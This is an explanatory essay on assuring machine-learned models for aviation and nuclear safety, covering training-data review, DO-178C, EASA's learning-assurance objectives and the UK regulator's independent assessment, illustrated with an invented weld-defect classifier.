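# Independent review of training data and architecture as assurance evidence for machine-learned models

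## Why reading the code is not enough for a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a person wrote. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots are examples. Engineers would like to use such models in aircraft, nuclear plants and other settings where a wrong output can injure someone. Before they do, somebody has to supply assurance, which is justified confidence that the system has a stated property, based on evidence that others can check. Engineers usually present that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links it to a claim about the system. If the claim concerns safety, they call the argument a safety case.

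Much of the assurance evidence for ordinary software comes from its source code. Some of that evidence comes from independent review, in which the examiners did not build the system and the builder does not control their judgement. A learned model also has source code, but a reviewer learns little from reading it about what the model will do. The reviewer can also examine the training data, the training records and the architecture, which is the fixed structure of inputs, layers, connections and outputs that engineers choose before training. Whether this reveals more about the model's behaviour is a newer question, and the answer depends on what code inspection achieves.

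### What inspection establishes for ordinary software

Developers of safety-related software start from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A trace then links each piece of code to the requirement it implements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. Reviewers can follow traces in both directions to find functions with no requirement, which may be unnecessary or add unwanted behaviour, and requirements with no function, often because the programmers forgot them.

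*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the classic procedure for finding faults by reading, which comes from IBM. The team has about four members, including the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator who preferably works on an unrelated project. Each member studies the documents alone. Then one of them talks the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the team looks for errors and leaves the repairs for later. At the insurer Aetna, such inspections found 82 percent of the known errors in a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Unit testing and the preparations for acceptance testing found the rest, and no more appeared in six months of use. This was one program by two programmers, so the percentage may not carry over to other projects. Fagan's definition of an error matters more here. It covers any condition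 that causes a malfunction or prevents expected or previously specified results, so the readers were comparing the code with what it was supposed to do.

People reading a program miss paths they did not think of. Static analysis, which computes facts about all possible runs of a program without running it, can partly make up for this. The analyser Astrée, for example, looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, an index outside its array or arithmetic overflow. For each point in the program, it computes a range guaranteed to include every value that can occur there. If no value in that range would trigger an error, the error is impossible. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the tool proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no such errors. The analysis took an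 hour and twenty minutes.

The ranges are deliberately too wide, so the tool also raises false alarms. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas report 467 alarms from their first run on a control program of about 200,000 lines, and 327 after they adjusted some options. Someone then has to eliminate each remaining alarm with a more precise analysis or show that the error cannot happen in reality. Once every alarm is resolved, the engineers know that the program will never divide by zero. To check that it moves the control surfaces by the right amount, they also need a requirement that gives that amount.

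AI has recently made this sort of work much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

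Another Anthropic experiment shows how much code review depends on knowing what the code should do. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 source code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are places where the software breaks a rule it should follow. The model rediscovered 11 from the code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. Several recent Claude models could recall most of the older bugs from training, so both counts may be somewhat inflated, but memory is a poor explanation for the gap because the same model was tested both ways. Reviewers of a learned model mostly have to work without such rules, because nobody can write most of them down.

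### How a learned model is made

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A firm takes an X-ray film of each weld and wants a classifier that flags the films showing a defect. It has 20,000 training images, 400 of them labelled defective, and 5,000 test images, 100 of them defective. Each film is 400 mm on a side, and a scanner turns it into an image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, each covering 0.1 mm. Software then reduces the image to 512 by 512 pixels, each covering about 0.78 mm, before the model receives it.

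Aravantinos and Diehl describe the usual order of work, which the firm would roughly follow. The firm collects and cleans the scans, and inspectors label each one "defective" or "sound". The firm keeps the 5,000 test images out of all later steps and sets aside some of the others, called validation images, for checks along the way. Engineers choose an architecture, settings such as how long to train, and a loss function, which is a formula that measures how wrong each of the model's answers is.

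Then training begins. Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label (1 for defective, 0 for sound), and $f(x_i; w)$ for the output of the model when its weights are $w$. With $N$ images and a loss function $\ell$, training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

The standard method is gradient descent. It starts from more or less random weights, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and shifts each weight a little in the helpful direction:

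$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L(w)$ collects those slopes, one per weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times, usually estimating the slopes from a small batch of images to save time. The engineers check the result on the validation images and, if they are unhappy with it, change the architecture or the settings and train again. They wait until they plan no more changes before measuring the model's performance on the held-out test data, the examples they kept out of training for this purpose.

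That measurement needs care even in a simple case. With the illustrative numbers above, a program that passed every weld regardless of the image would be right on 4,900 of the 5,000 test images, or 98 percent, and would miss all 100 defects.

Much of this is ordinary code. Programmers write the routines that load and resize the images, define the architecture, compute the loss and run the training loop, as well as the inference code, which applies the finished model to new films. But as Aravantinos and Diehl observe, training changes none of this code, only values in memory. If the firm ran the same program on chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, it would get a different product without changing a line of code.

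### Where the link from requirement to implementation breaks

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements generally cannot exist for the tasks people give to neural networks (learned models built from layers of simple connected units). If engineers could split "recognise a defective weld" into steps precise enough to code, they could write the program by hand. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, makes much the same argument. Aviation's standards bodies also accept that there is a gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards suit machine learning. Slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) contrast source code, which engineers can trace to functional requirements, with a machine-developed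 low-level design, which they cannot trace directly.

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, say that the training data takes the place of the missing requirements, as an abstract form of low-level requirement. Adelard says more bluntly that the training data "provides the specification". Aravantinos and Diehl also include the architecture and the learning settings, because a training program needs all three to produce the weights. Their view seems better, because the data specifies the desired output only for a finite list of images. For every other image, the output depends on how the architecture and the settings lead the model to generalize from those examples, which a reviewer could not assess from the data alone.

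Training data is also a poor specification, because people judge a program against its specification and the data can itself be wrong. If inspectors in the weld example had marked 30 of the cracked welds as sound (an illustrative number, like the others), a model that reproduced their mistakes would agree with its data but fail the firm's actual requirement, which is to find defects. Adelard expects such inconsistencies between what the designers want and what the data represents, and regards them as a serious obstacle to justifying the model's behaviour. Someone therefore has to compare the data with the requirement, as well as check that the model fits the data.

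Banks and Ashmore assess machine learning against five principles shared by software safety standards. These require developers to identify safety requirements for the whole system, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down, show that the implementation satisfies them, find and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces, and reach a level of confidence that matches the risk. In their judgement, machine-learning practice in 2019 could arguably satisfy only the first and last. The other three rely on being able to state or predict exact behaviour.

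Reading the weights does not restore the link either. Gradient descent adjusts each weight using a slope averaged over training images of all kinds, so images of cracked, porous and sound welds all affect its final value. The same weight then helps compute the output for many different films. Adelard concludes that ascribing a failure to particular weights is often very difficult, or meaningless. A reviewer who opens the file of weights finds a list of numbers, often millions of them, with no equivalent of the comment above the function.

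Correcting a fault in a learned model is different from correcting one in a hand-written program. Suppose the example classifier misses cracks near the edge of the film. In a hand-written program, an engineer would find the lines that handle the border, change them, work out which other parts are affected, and repeat the relevant tests. Such changes have side effects too, but the program's structure helps the engineer predict them. For the learned model, the firm can add films with cracks at the edge and train again. The new films enter the average and change the slope for every weight, so the new model may also respond differently to gas pores in the middle of the film, which nobody intended. Adelard holds that such a change affects behaviour across all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors, and that nobody can currently predict the effect for any but the simplest models. Even the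 order of the training images can make a significant difference. Adelard therefore expects the model to need complete revalidation after any change to the training inputs.

### What reading the code can still find

The code around the weights is still worth inspecting. Banks and Ashmore note that developers can write high-level and low-level requirements for the learning algorithm and verify it in the normal way. Adelard adds that static analysis can prove that the implementation has no run-time errors.

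Human readers can look for faults that make a model worse, or make it look better than it is, without crashing the program. A loading routine may sort the images but not the labels. A careless split may leave copies of test images among the training images, which inflates the test result. The inference code may scale brightness differently from the training code, so that the model receives images unlike any it trained on. A training-only operation, such as dropout, which disables random parts of a network, may stay switched on during use. Aravantinos and Diehl mention that in practice a single true-or-false flag often controls the switch between training and use. A reader can catch these faults because each one violates a rule that people can state, such as "scale the images the same way in both places".

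In the weld example, again with illustrative numbers, a reader would also find the line that shrinks each scan to 512 by 512 pixels. The line may do exactly what its author intended, but the reader can't tell from the code whether a 0.78 mm pixel is fine enough, because that depends on the smallest defect the firm needs to catch.

### What a review of data and architecture would have to show

Adelard treats testing as necessary but doubts that more testing can make up for what reading the code misses. There are too many possible inputs to cover. A model's output can also vary erratically between similar inputs, so passing two tests is weak evidence about the cases between them. And developers often split a single collection into training and test images, so the test images share whatever is wrong with the training images.

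A learned model can go wrong even if its code is flawless. In a medical example from Adelard, a model meant to detect anomalies in radiograms could instead learn to detect the hospital name printed on the image, if most of the positive examples came from one hospital. Test images from the same collection would carry the same names, so the model would score well on them. Someone who looked at the images and asked where they came from would have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

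Others have made this case for reviewing the data in more general terms. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for gathering assurance evidence, starts from the premise that assurance can come only from understanding the whole process that produces and uses a model, beginning with data management. Banks and Ashmore identify nine areas in which a safety argument needs confidence in the training data, including its sufficiency, freedom from bias and internal consistency. They derived these areas from the checks that aviation software standards apply to low-level requirements. They say this suggests that the areas are necessary but does not show that they are enough.

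It is harder to say what such a review is evidence of. Reviewers might establish that the training records are accurate and that the data represents the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. But an operator also wants to know that the model will behave acceptably in that domain. Adelard warns that it will be challenging, if not impossible, to show that meeting the requirements on the data is sufficient to meet the requirements on the model, because nobody understands well enough how data and algorithm combine to produce behaviour. For the invented weld classifier, with its illustrative 400 defective films, a reviewer could confirm that those films include every type of crack the firm cares about. That would still leave open how much more confident anyone should be that the model will flag the next cracked weld.

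## What aviation asks a reviewer to check

Aviation authorities have decades of practice in judging hand-written flight software. Since 2019, European regulators and industry have been working out how much of that practice applies to learned models. Their documents list objectives for checking the data, the training and the finished model. Many of these objectives replace parts of an existing standard, so they are hard to follow without knowing how that standard works.

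### DO-178C and its levels

The standard is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it as ED-12C. American and European authorities accept compliance with it as a way of showing that flight software meets their rules.

Safety engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect sets the software's level, from A (most critical) to E, and each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet and document. One objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Higher levels have more objectives, and the developer must meet more of them "with independence".

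| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition in a decision, by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
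| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No structural target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No structural target |

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. For verification, someone other than the developer of an item must check it, or a tool must do an equivalent check. For quality assurance, the checker also needs the authority to make the developers correct problems. The checker can be a colleague of the developer, so the standard's independence requirement is weaker than review by people whose judgement the builder does not control. The aviation authority, or engineers acting for it, also audits samples of the records, usually at four points between planning and final approval.

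At level C, the five objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance. Someone other than the developers must confirm that they followed their plans and standards, but no level C objective requires a second person to review the requirements, code or tests. This matters for learned models because European regulators do not, for now, intend to accept them above level C.

DO-178C also requires traces between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can find requirements that lack code or tests, and code or tests that lack a requirement. Structural coverage adds a check on the tests. Testers write test cases from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for, and the developer has to find out which.

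The level A version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software around the invented weld classifier sends a film to a human inspector if the scan is readable and either the model's score is high or the weld is on a critical list. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first, the scan is readable, the score is high and the weld is not on the list, so the film goes to the inspector. The second test repeats the first with an unreadable scan, and the third repeats the first with a low score. In both cases the film is not sent. The fourth repeats the third with the weld on the list, and the film is sent. Each comparison changes one condition and reverses the outcome.

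### Which parts fail for weights

Much of this still applies to a learned model. The firm can write high-level requirements for the whole classifier and test against them, control the versions of its data and weights, and review the inference code line by line. But a reviewer cannot apply the objectives for low-level requirements, such as checking that they are accurate and that the tests cover them, because the weights have no low-level requirements.

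Structural coverage is a weak check for a different reason, which is that a learned model meets it too easily. Inference code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single film runs nearly all of them. If the model flags one film and clears another, the tests have also covered both outcomes of the final decision. Two of the 5,000 test films (an illustrative number) could therefore come close to the target for level B while showing almost nothing about whether the model can detect cracks. Testers could instead count how many units in the network their films switch on. That target is harder to meet, but no requirement states when a given unit should be on, so a reviewer cannot tell whether an idle unit indicates a missing test, an unwanted function or no problem.

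Under DO-178C, traces and coverage together let a reviewer conclude that the code does nothing beyond its requirements. A reviewer of a model's weights has neither, so they need some other reason to believe that the model has learned nothing unwanted.

### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right side goes back up through tests of increasingly large parts. Between 2019 and 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing machine-learning software for aircraft, ran two joint projects that turned the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The first half of the W goes from data management through learning management and training to a check of the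 trained model. In the second half, developers convert that model for the aircraft's hardware and check it again. A final step, "independent data and learning verification", rechecks whether the developers used the right data correctly throughout.

The model is verified twice because it changes in between. It is usually trained on large computers that would not fit in an aircraft, and engineers may simplify it or convert its arithmetic before installing it. Cima and colleagues stress that the installed model must keep the performance measured on the developers' machines.

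EASA turned the W-shaped process into numbered objectives in its concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, published in 2024, has eight objectives on data management, sixteen on learning and twelve on implementation, and others on planning, safety assessment and human factors. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned and systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and handles new inputs. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

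### Requirements and data

The applicant (the company seeking approval) first defines the operating domain by listing its parameters, their ranges and any dependencies between them. EASA expects subject matter experts to check whether this list is correct and complete. For the weld classifier, the parameters might include steel thickness, film darkness and crack length.

The reviewer next checks the data quality requirements, which partly replace the missing low-level requirements. They cover the data's relevance, origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection against corruption, and how separate the training and test sets must be. In the weld example, the resolution requirement would have to determine whether 0.78 mm pixels (an illustrative figure) are fine enough.

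The data management objectives then cover the collection, labelling and preparation of data and its division into training, validation and test sets. Reviewers should be able to trace every data set back to its source and repeat every operation on it. EASA tells applicants to look for errors such as data from a single source, different cameras in development and operation, mistakes by human labellers, and damage done while cleaning the data or removing supposed outliers. The applicant also has to assess whether the data is complete and representative. EASA lists several methods for this but still expects extensive expert judgement.

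EASA defines independent data sets as ones that share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence", but its advice on checking this explains independence only as having no data point in common. Suppose the firm in the weld example took two films of the same joint and put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A search for duplicate files would find nothing, yet the model would be tested on a weld it was trained on. A reviewer should apply the full definition and ask how the films were related when the firm made them. For less critical applications, EASA would allow some overlap between the sets.

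### Training and the trained model

Before training begins, the applicant describes the architecture and records the reasons for the main choices. These include the learning algorithm, the starting weights, the settings, the performance expected on each data set, and how the loss function relates to the performance that matters in use. The last item matters because, in the weld example, sound welds far outnumber defective ones, so the average loss could fall a long way without the model becoming much better at finding cracks. The applicant must also confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept models that do.

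One objective in this group has no ready solution for large networks. EASA asks for a quantified bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than it did in development, but acknowledges that the mathematical bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

During training, the applicant keeps the loss and error curves, the results on the validation images, and evidence that the process is reproducible. No one uses the test set until training is finished. If the test result is poor and the team goes back to change the data or settings, it may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Cima and colleagues corrected the wording of the first project's report because it could have suggested that developers may consult the test set while choosing a model.

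Several further objectives concern how the trained model behaves. The applicant tests it against its requirements and examines how much it would change if some training images or the random starting weights were different. The applicant also checks the stability of the finished model, which means that a small change to the input should make only a small change to the output. EASA writes this as

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$$

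Here $x$ is an input, $x'$ is a slightly altered version of it, $f$ is the model, $\delta$ limits the change in the input, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the output. The applicant chooses both limits, so a reviewer has to check whether $\delta$ is as large as the disturbances the model will meet. For the weld classifier, one such disturbance might be the difference between two scans of the same film. Tests in adverse conditions also include inputs from outside the operating domain and inputs designed to mislead the model.

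EASA also wants the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of operating parameters. This is the closest the concept paper comes to structural coverage, applied to the operating domain instead of the code. Suppose, for illustration, that the weld firm describes its domain by six parameters and splits each into four bands. There are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ combinations of all six, too many to cover with 100 defective test films. Taking the parameters two at a time gives 15 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 240 in total, and every film counts towards 15 of them. The firm could cover all 240, but each would contain about six defective films on average ($100/16$), too few to measure a detection rate precisely. Combinations of three parameters, such as a short crack in thick steel on a dark film, would average fewer than two films, and some might have none.

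### Implementation and the closing check

Once the trained model passes its tests, engineers freeze it and convert it for the target hardware. The applicant lists every conversion and optimisation, confirms that none has harmed the model's properties, and assesses the differences between the training computer and the aircraft's. The applicant must then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model and explain any difference from the earlier results. Conventional software assurance, including DO-178C, covers the inference code. EASA notes that graphics processors, the chips that run many neural networks, will need new guidance because existing hardware rules do not account for some of their features, such as unpredictable timing.

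If an applicant starts from a model that someone else trained, EASA asks them to compare the model's original purpose and operating domain with the new ones and to check whether adequate documentation exists. A model downloaded from the internet may well lack it.

The last technical step in the concept paper is "verification of verification", in which the applicant reconsiders whether the operating domain was right, whether all three data sets meet their requirements, whether the test set covers the whole domain, and whether the test procedures and results are correct. According to EASA, this supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. The support is weaker than what traces and coverage give for code. The step shows that no planned check was skipped, but it would miss unintended behaviour that the checks were not designed to detect.

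This step was called "independent" in the joint projects with Daedalean, but EASA assigns it to the applicant. EASA defines independence in assurance much as DO-178C does. In its example, the developer of a requirement does not "solely" perform the validation, so the developer can still take part. Some objectives require independence at certain levels. Applicants must also make their systems auditable by outside parties, including the authorities, but this allows outside review without requiring it. EASA (2026) left the matter open in a paper for the Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggesting that they ask "What can be reviewed directly, and what may need independent assessment?"

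### The limits regulators have set

EASA will at first accept learned models only at level C or below, because there is little operating experience and nobody has yet found acceptable ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Models trained without labels are limited to level D or below. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a part a lower level by surrounding it with redundant equipment, but EASA rules this out for items inside the machine-learning component.

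Two newer documents extend the framework. One is proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) published on 3 June 2026, with comments accepted until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers what EASA calls advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation. Issue 02 covered only systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight.

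The other document, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, begins to turn the guidance into regulatory material. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that answer the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The training company CAE explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal sets high-level, technology-neutral requirements instead of amending the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual domains in 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or issued the second, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

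Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and EASA plans to refine its guidance as that work progresses. The August 2025 draft has limits much like EASA's. SAE International and EUROCAE restricted it to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, up to level C, and left information security and human factors for later. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

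### Overarching Properties

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, has sponsored work on a different approach. Instead of listing activities, it names three properties that a finished system should have. C. Michael Holloway of NASA explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people actually want.
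- Correctness: the implementation does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant then argues that the system has all three, using whatever evidence suits the product. This argument is an assurance case whose top claims are fixed in advance.

One reason to want such an argument is that DO-178C never directly explains how its objectives add up to software that is safe enough. Holloway's *Explicate '78* (2015) pointed this out and set out to reconstruct the missing argument. Engineers can accept the gap for hand-written code because they have long experience of what the activities achieve. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, a 2023 report by GE researchers for the FAA, judged the traditional process-based approach inadequate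 for systems that contain learned models and explored the Overarching Properties as an alternative. Its case against relying on the old objectives is strong, because a record that developers followed a procedure is evidence about the product only if there is some reason to expect the procedure to produce good products, and much of the original reason does not apply to learned weights.

These properties are still hard to show. Correctness needs a definition of the intended behaviour, and for the weld classifier that definition can hardly be more exact than "flag films that show a defect", plus an acceptable error rate. Innocuity is even harder to show. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find a function that no requirement calls for and examine what it does. But if a network had learned to react to the handwriting on a film, there would be no separate part to examine, because the same weights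 would also help it find cracks. The approach also depends more on the reviewer, who must judge a new argument for each product without a standard checklist.

### Does following the process say anything about the model?

A developer can follow a careful process and still produce a bad model. Suppose the weld firm defines its domain, traces every image to its source, keeps the test set separate and files all its training curves. Its model might still miss 30 of the 100 defective test films, or it might miss only two (both numbers are illustrative). The documents would look the same in either case, so by themselves they give no reason to expect one result over the other.

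That objection is not decisive, because the objectives cover more than paperwork. At least six of EASA's sixteen learning objectives require someone to measure the trained model, and several of the implementation objectives repeat the measurements on the final hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE defend their standard, ED-324, in similar terms. They call it a performance-based approach because, in their view, safety in machine learning is a matter of meeting performance thresholds and deciding which errors are acceptable. They also keep the usual assessment of how a failure would affect the aircraft, and bar the standard's use where the effect would be worse than level C allows. This should limit the damage if the activities prove less than the two organisations hope.

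Defenders can also point to DO-178C's record, since investigators have traced very few, if any, fatal airliner accidents to code that departed from its requirements. That record may not transfer to learned models, however. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down largely met its requirements. The fault lay in the requirements, which let it act on a single bad sensor. A process that checks code against requirements is weakest when the requirements are wrong. With a learned model, the mistakes may be in the training data, and 20,000 labelled films (an illustrative number) are harder to check than a page of text. There is little direct experience to counter this concern. Cima and colleagues report that others have successfully tried the W-shaped process on further aviation applications, but a successful trial mainly shows that engineers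 can carry out the process.

The better defence of the process objectives is that they help a reviewer judge how far to trust the measurements. A detection rate of 98 percent means little if test films leaked into training, if every film came from one workshop, or if the firm later installed a different version of the model. The test score alone would not reveal any of these problems, and records of the data and training are the main way to rule them out. Process evidence therefore bears on the product indirectly, by helping a reviewer decide whether to believe the measurements of how well the model did on the cases tested.

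EASA does not expect the two together to be enough in every case. Where an applicant can only partly meet the learning objectives, EASA proposes monitoring the model's output during operation and switching to a conventional backup system when it looks wrong.

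## What nuclear regulation asks of independent assessors

British nuclear regulation relies more on outside checking than aviation regulation does. When a computer protects a reactor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two separate reasons for trusting it. The supplier has to show that it built the system well, and people independent of the supplier have to examine the finished product. ONR developed this approach for ordinary software, and its consultants have since asked how much of it works for learned models.

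### Production excellence and independent confidence building

ONR's inspectors judge such cases using its guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which calls the two justifications "legs".

The production excellence leg consists of evidence that developers followed good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. They must apply accepted design standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system must verify each phase and test the assembled system before it goes to the site. People who had no part in specifying, designing or making the system must then demonstrate it at the site.

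The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures, which are a separate assessment of whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. They have three elements:

- Checking the final software. A team independent of the suppliers checks all of it, preferably by different methods, and carries out a "searching analysis" that includes static analysis.
- Checking the design and production processes. Among other things, the team asks whether the specification was adequate and whether the developers interpreted and followed it correctly.
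- Assessing the test programme. The team considers all the testing, whether each test traces back to the specification, and whether the results show that the system meets it.

The assessors must be independent of the people who specified the system as well as those who supplied it. ONR wants them to use different methods where they reasonably can, since a second team with the same tools could easily miss the same faults. They normally work on the version the supplier will deliver, after the supplier has finished its own verification. For the most critical systems, a further group of qualified people judges whether the assessors chose an adequate combination of checks. Assessors must also show that a technique works before they rely on it, and a new technique needs an especially thorough demonstration. That demonstration could be difficult for tools that look inside neural networks.

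The assessors' independence is limited because the licensee, which runs the site and is responsible for its safety, arranges the assessment. The assessors may depend for their fees on a company that wants the plant to start. ONR's inspectors judge the safety case after the assessment.

If the assessors find a significant number of faults, ONR treats them as evidence against the production process as well as the system. The licensee must correct the faults, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its requirements. Strength in one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

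The amount of work depends on the system's class, from 1 (most important to safety) to 3, and on the reliability the licensee claims. ONR expresses reliability as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when it has to act. Without a robust justification, a licensee can generally claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system. Even with both legs in place, the best claim for a single system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

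Assessors can support such a number with statistical testing. Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of demands. If the tests are independent and resemble real demands, the chance of passing $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 99 percent confidence that $p$ is no more than 1 in 10,000, a system with exactly that failure rate should have at most a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 46{,}050$$

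ONR gives the same figure, about 46,000 tests without a failure. For the invented weld classifier, each demand would be a defective film, and the firm's test set has only 100 of those (an illustrative number). If the model caught all 100, the firm could claim with the same confidence only that the model misses fewer than 4.5 percent of defective films.

### Sizewell B and its successors

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system is a set of computers that read instruments around the plant and shut the reactor down if conditions become unsafe. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes an examination of the system's software that began after the code was written. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that translates a program into mathematical form and can compare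 what each part computes with a mathematical statement of what it should compute. Ward's references suggest that TA Consultancy Services, which wrote a management guide for MALPAS, did the analysis.

Analysing source code helps only if the plant runs the program that the analysts read. At Sizewell B, a compiler turned the code into machine instructions, which engineers stored in memory chips (PROMs). Ward cites a 1992 paper by Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, on how to show that the chips match the source code. Reviewers of a learned model have a similar problem in checking whether the installed weights came from the recorded training run.

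The analysts' findings are harder to establish. In the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a study group asked for a detailed record of the Sizewell B licensing experience while people still remembered it, so a full account evidently did not exist by then. The group called recent British experience, almost certainly meaning Sizewell B, "very expensive" for each safety function, given the rather modest reliability that the regulator eventually accepted. Developers in other industries were aiming for costs orders of magnitude lower within five years, and the group wanted the nuclear industry to find out whether it could do the same.

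Stroud, of the consultancy Adelard, describes a more recent static analysis of input and output modules from a mature, widely used industrial control system. The analysts had to work with code that had been translated back from assembly language into C. They used a tool to check for eight kinds of defect, which produced 2,462 initial findings in 165,785 lines, or about 15 per thousand lines. An engineer still had to decide which findings were real faults. At an assumed half an hour each, that would take one person about 33 working weeks.

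Independent assessment of reactor protection software continued despite its cost. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020), the engineering firm Atkins won the job of assessing this software for two new reactors in Somerset. It planned to carry out the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool MALPAS. Such a proof needs a precise specification, which a learned model lacks.

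### What the legs are supposed to prove together

Sizewell B illustrates the kind of work assessors do, but not how much confidence that work should add. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard looked for the reasoning behind the two legs and came up with three possible readings:

- Each leg shows by itself that the system is fit for its purpose. Having both adds confidence because the assessors designed their checks without using the production results, so the two cases are less likely to share a mistake.
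- Production excellence shows that the system is fit for its purpose. The independent assessors know that case and concentrate on the places where it looks weak, so their own examination is only partial.
- Production excellence shows that the process and its documents are good, and the independent assessment has to show that the system is fit for its purpose.

The value of a training data review depends on which of these ONR means. If the independent leg has to establish fitness by itself, a data review cannot be enough, because it does not show how the model behaves. It makes most sense as a targeted check of where the developer's test results are most likely to mislead, for example where test films came from the same welds as the training films. Reviewers who start from the developer's account may miss what the developer missed. Adelard nevertheless thought that assessors might do better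 to know the production findings when choosing their methods.

Adelard also complained, more basically, that ONR's guidance explains too little of its rationale. It does not make clear whether independence is meant to guard against errors in shared tools, a shared way of thinking, organisational failures or doubts about the underlying theory. It also does not connect each technique to a claim about the system. As with DO-178C, experience has to make up for what the guidance leaves out, and there is little experience with learned models. Even a technique that improves software on average may not have improved a particular system.

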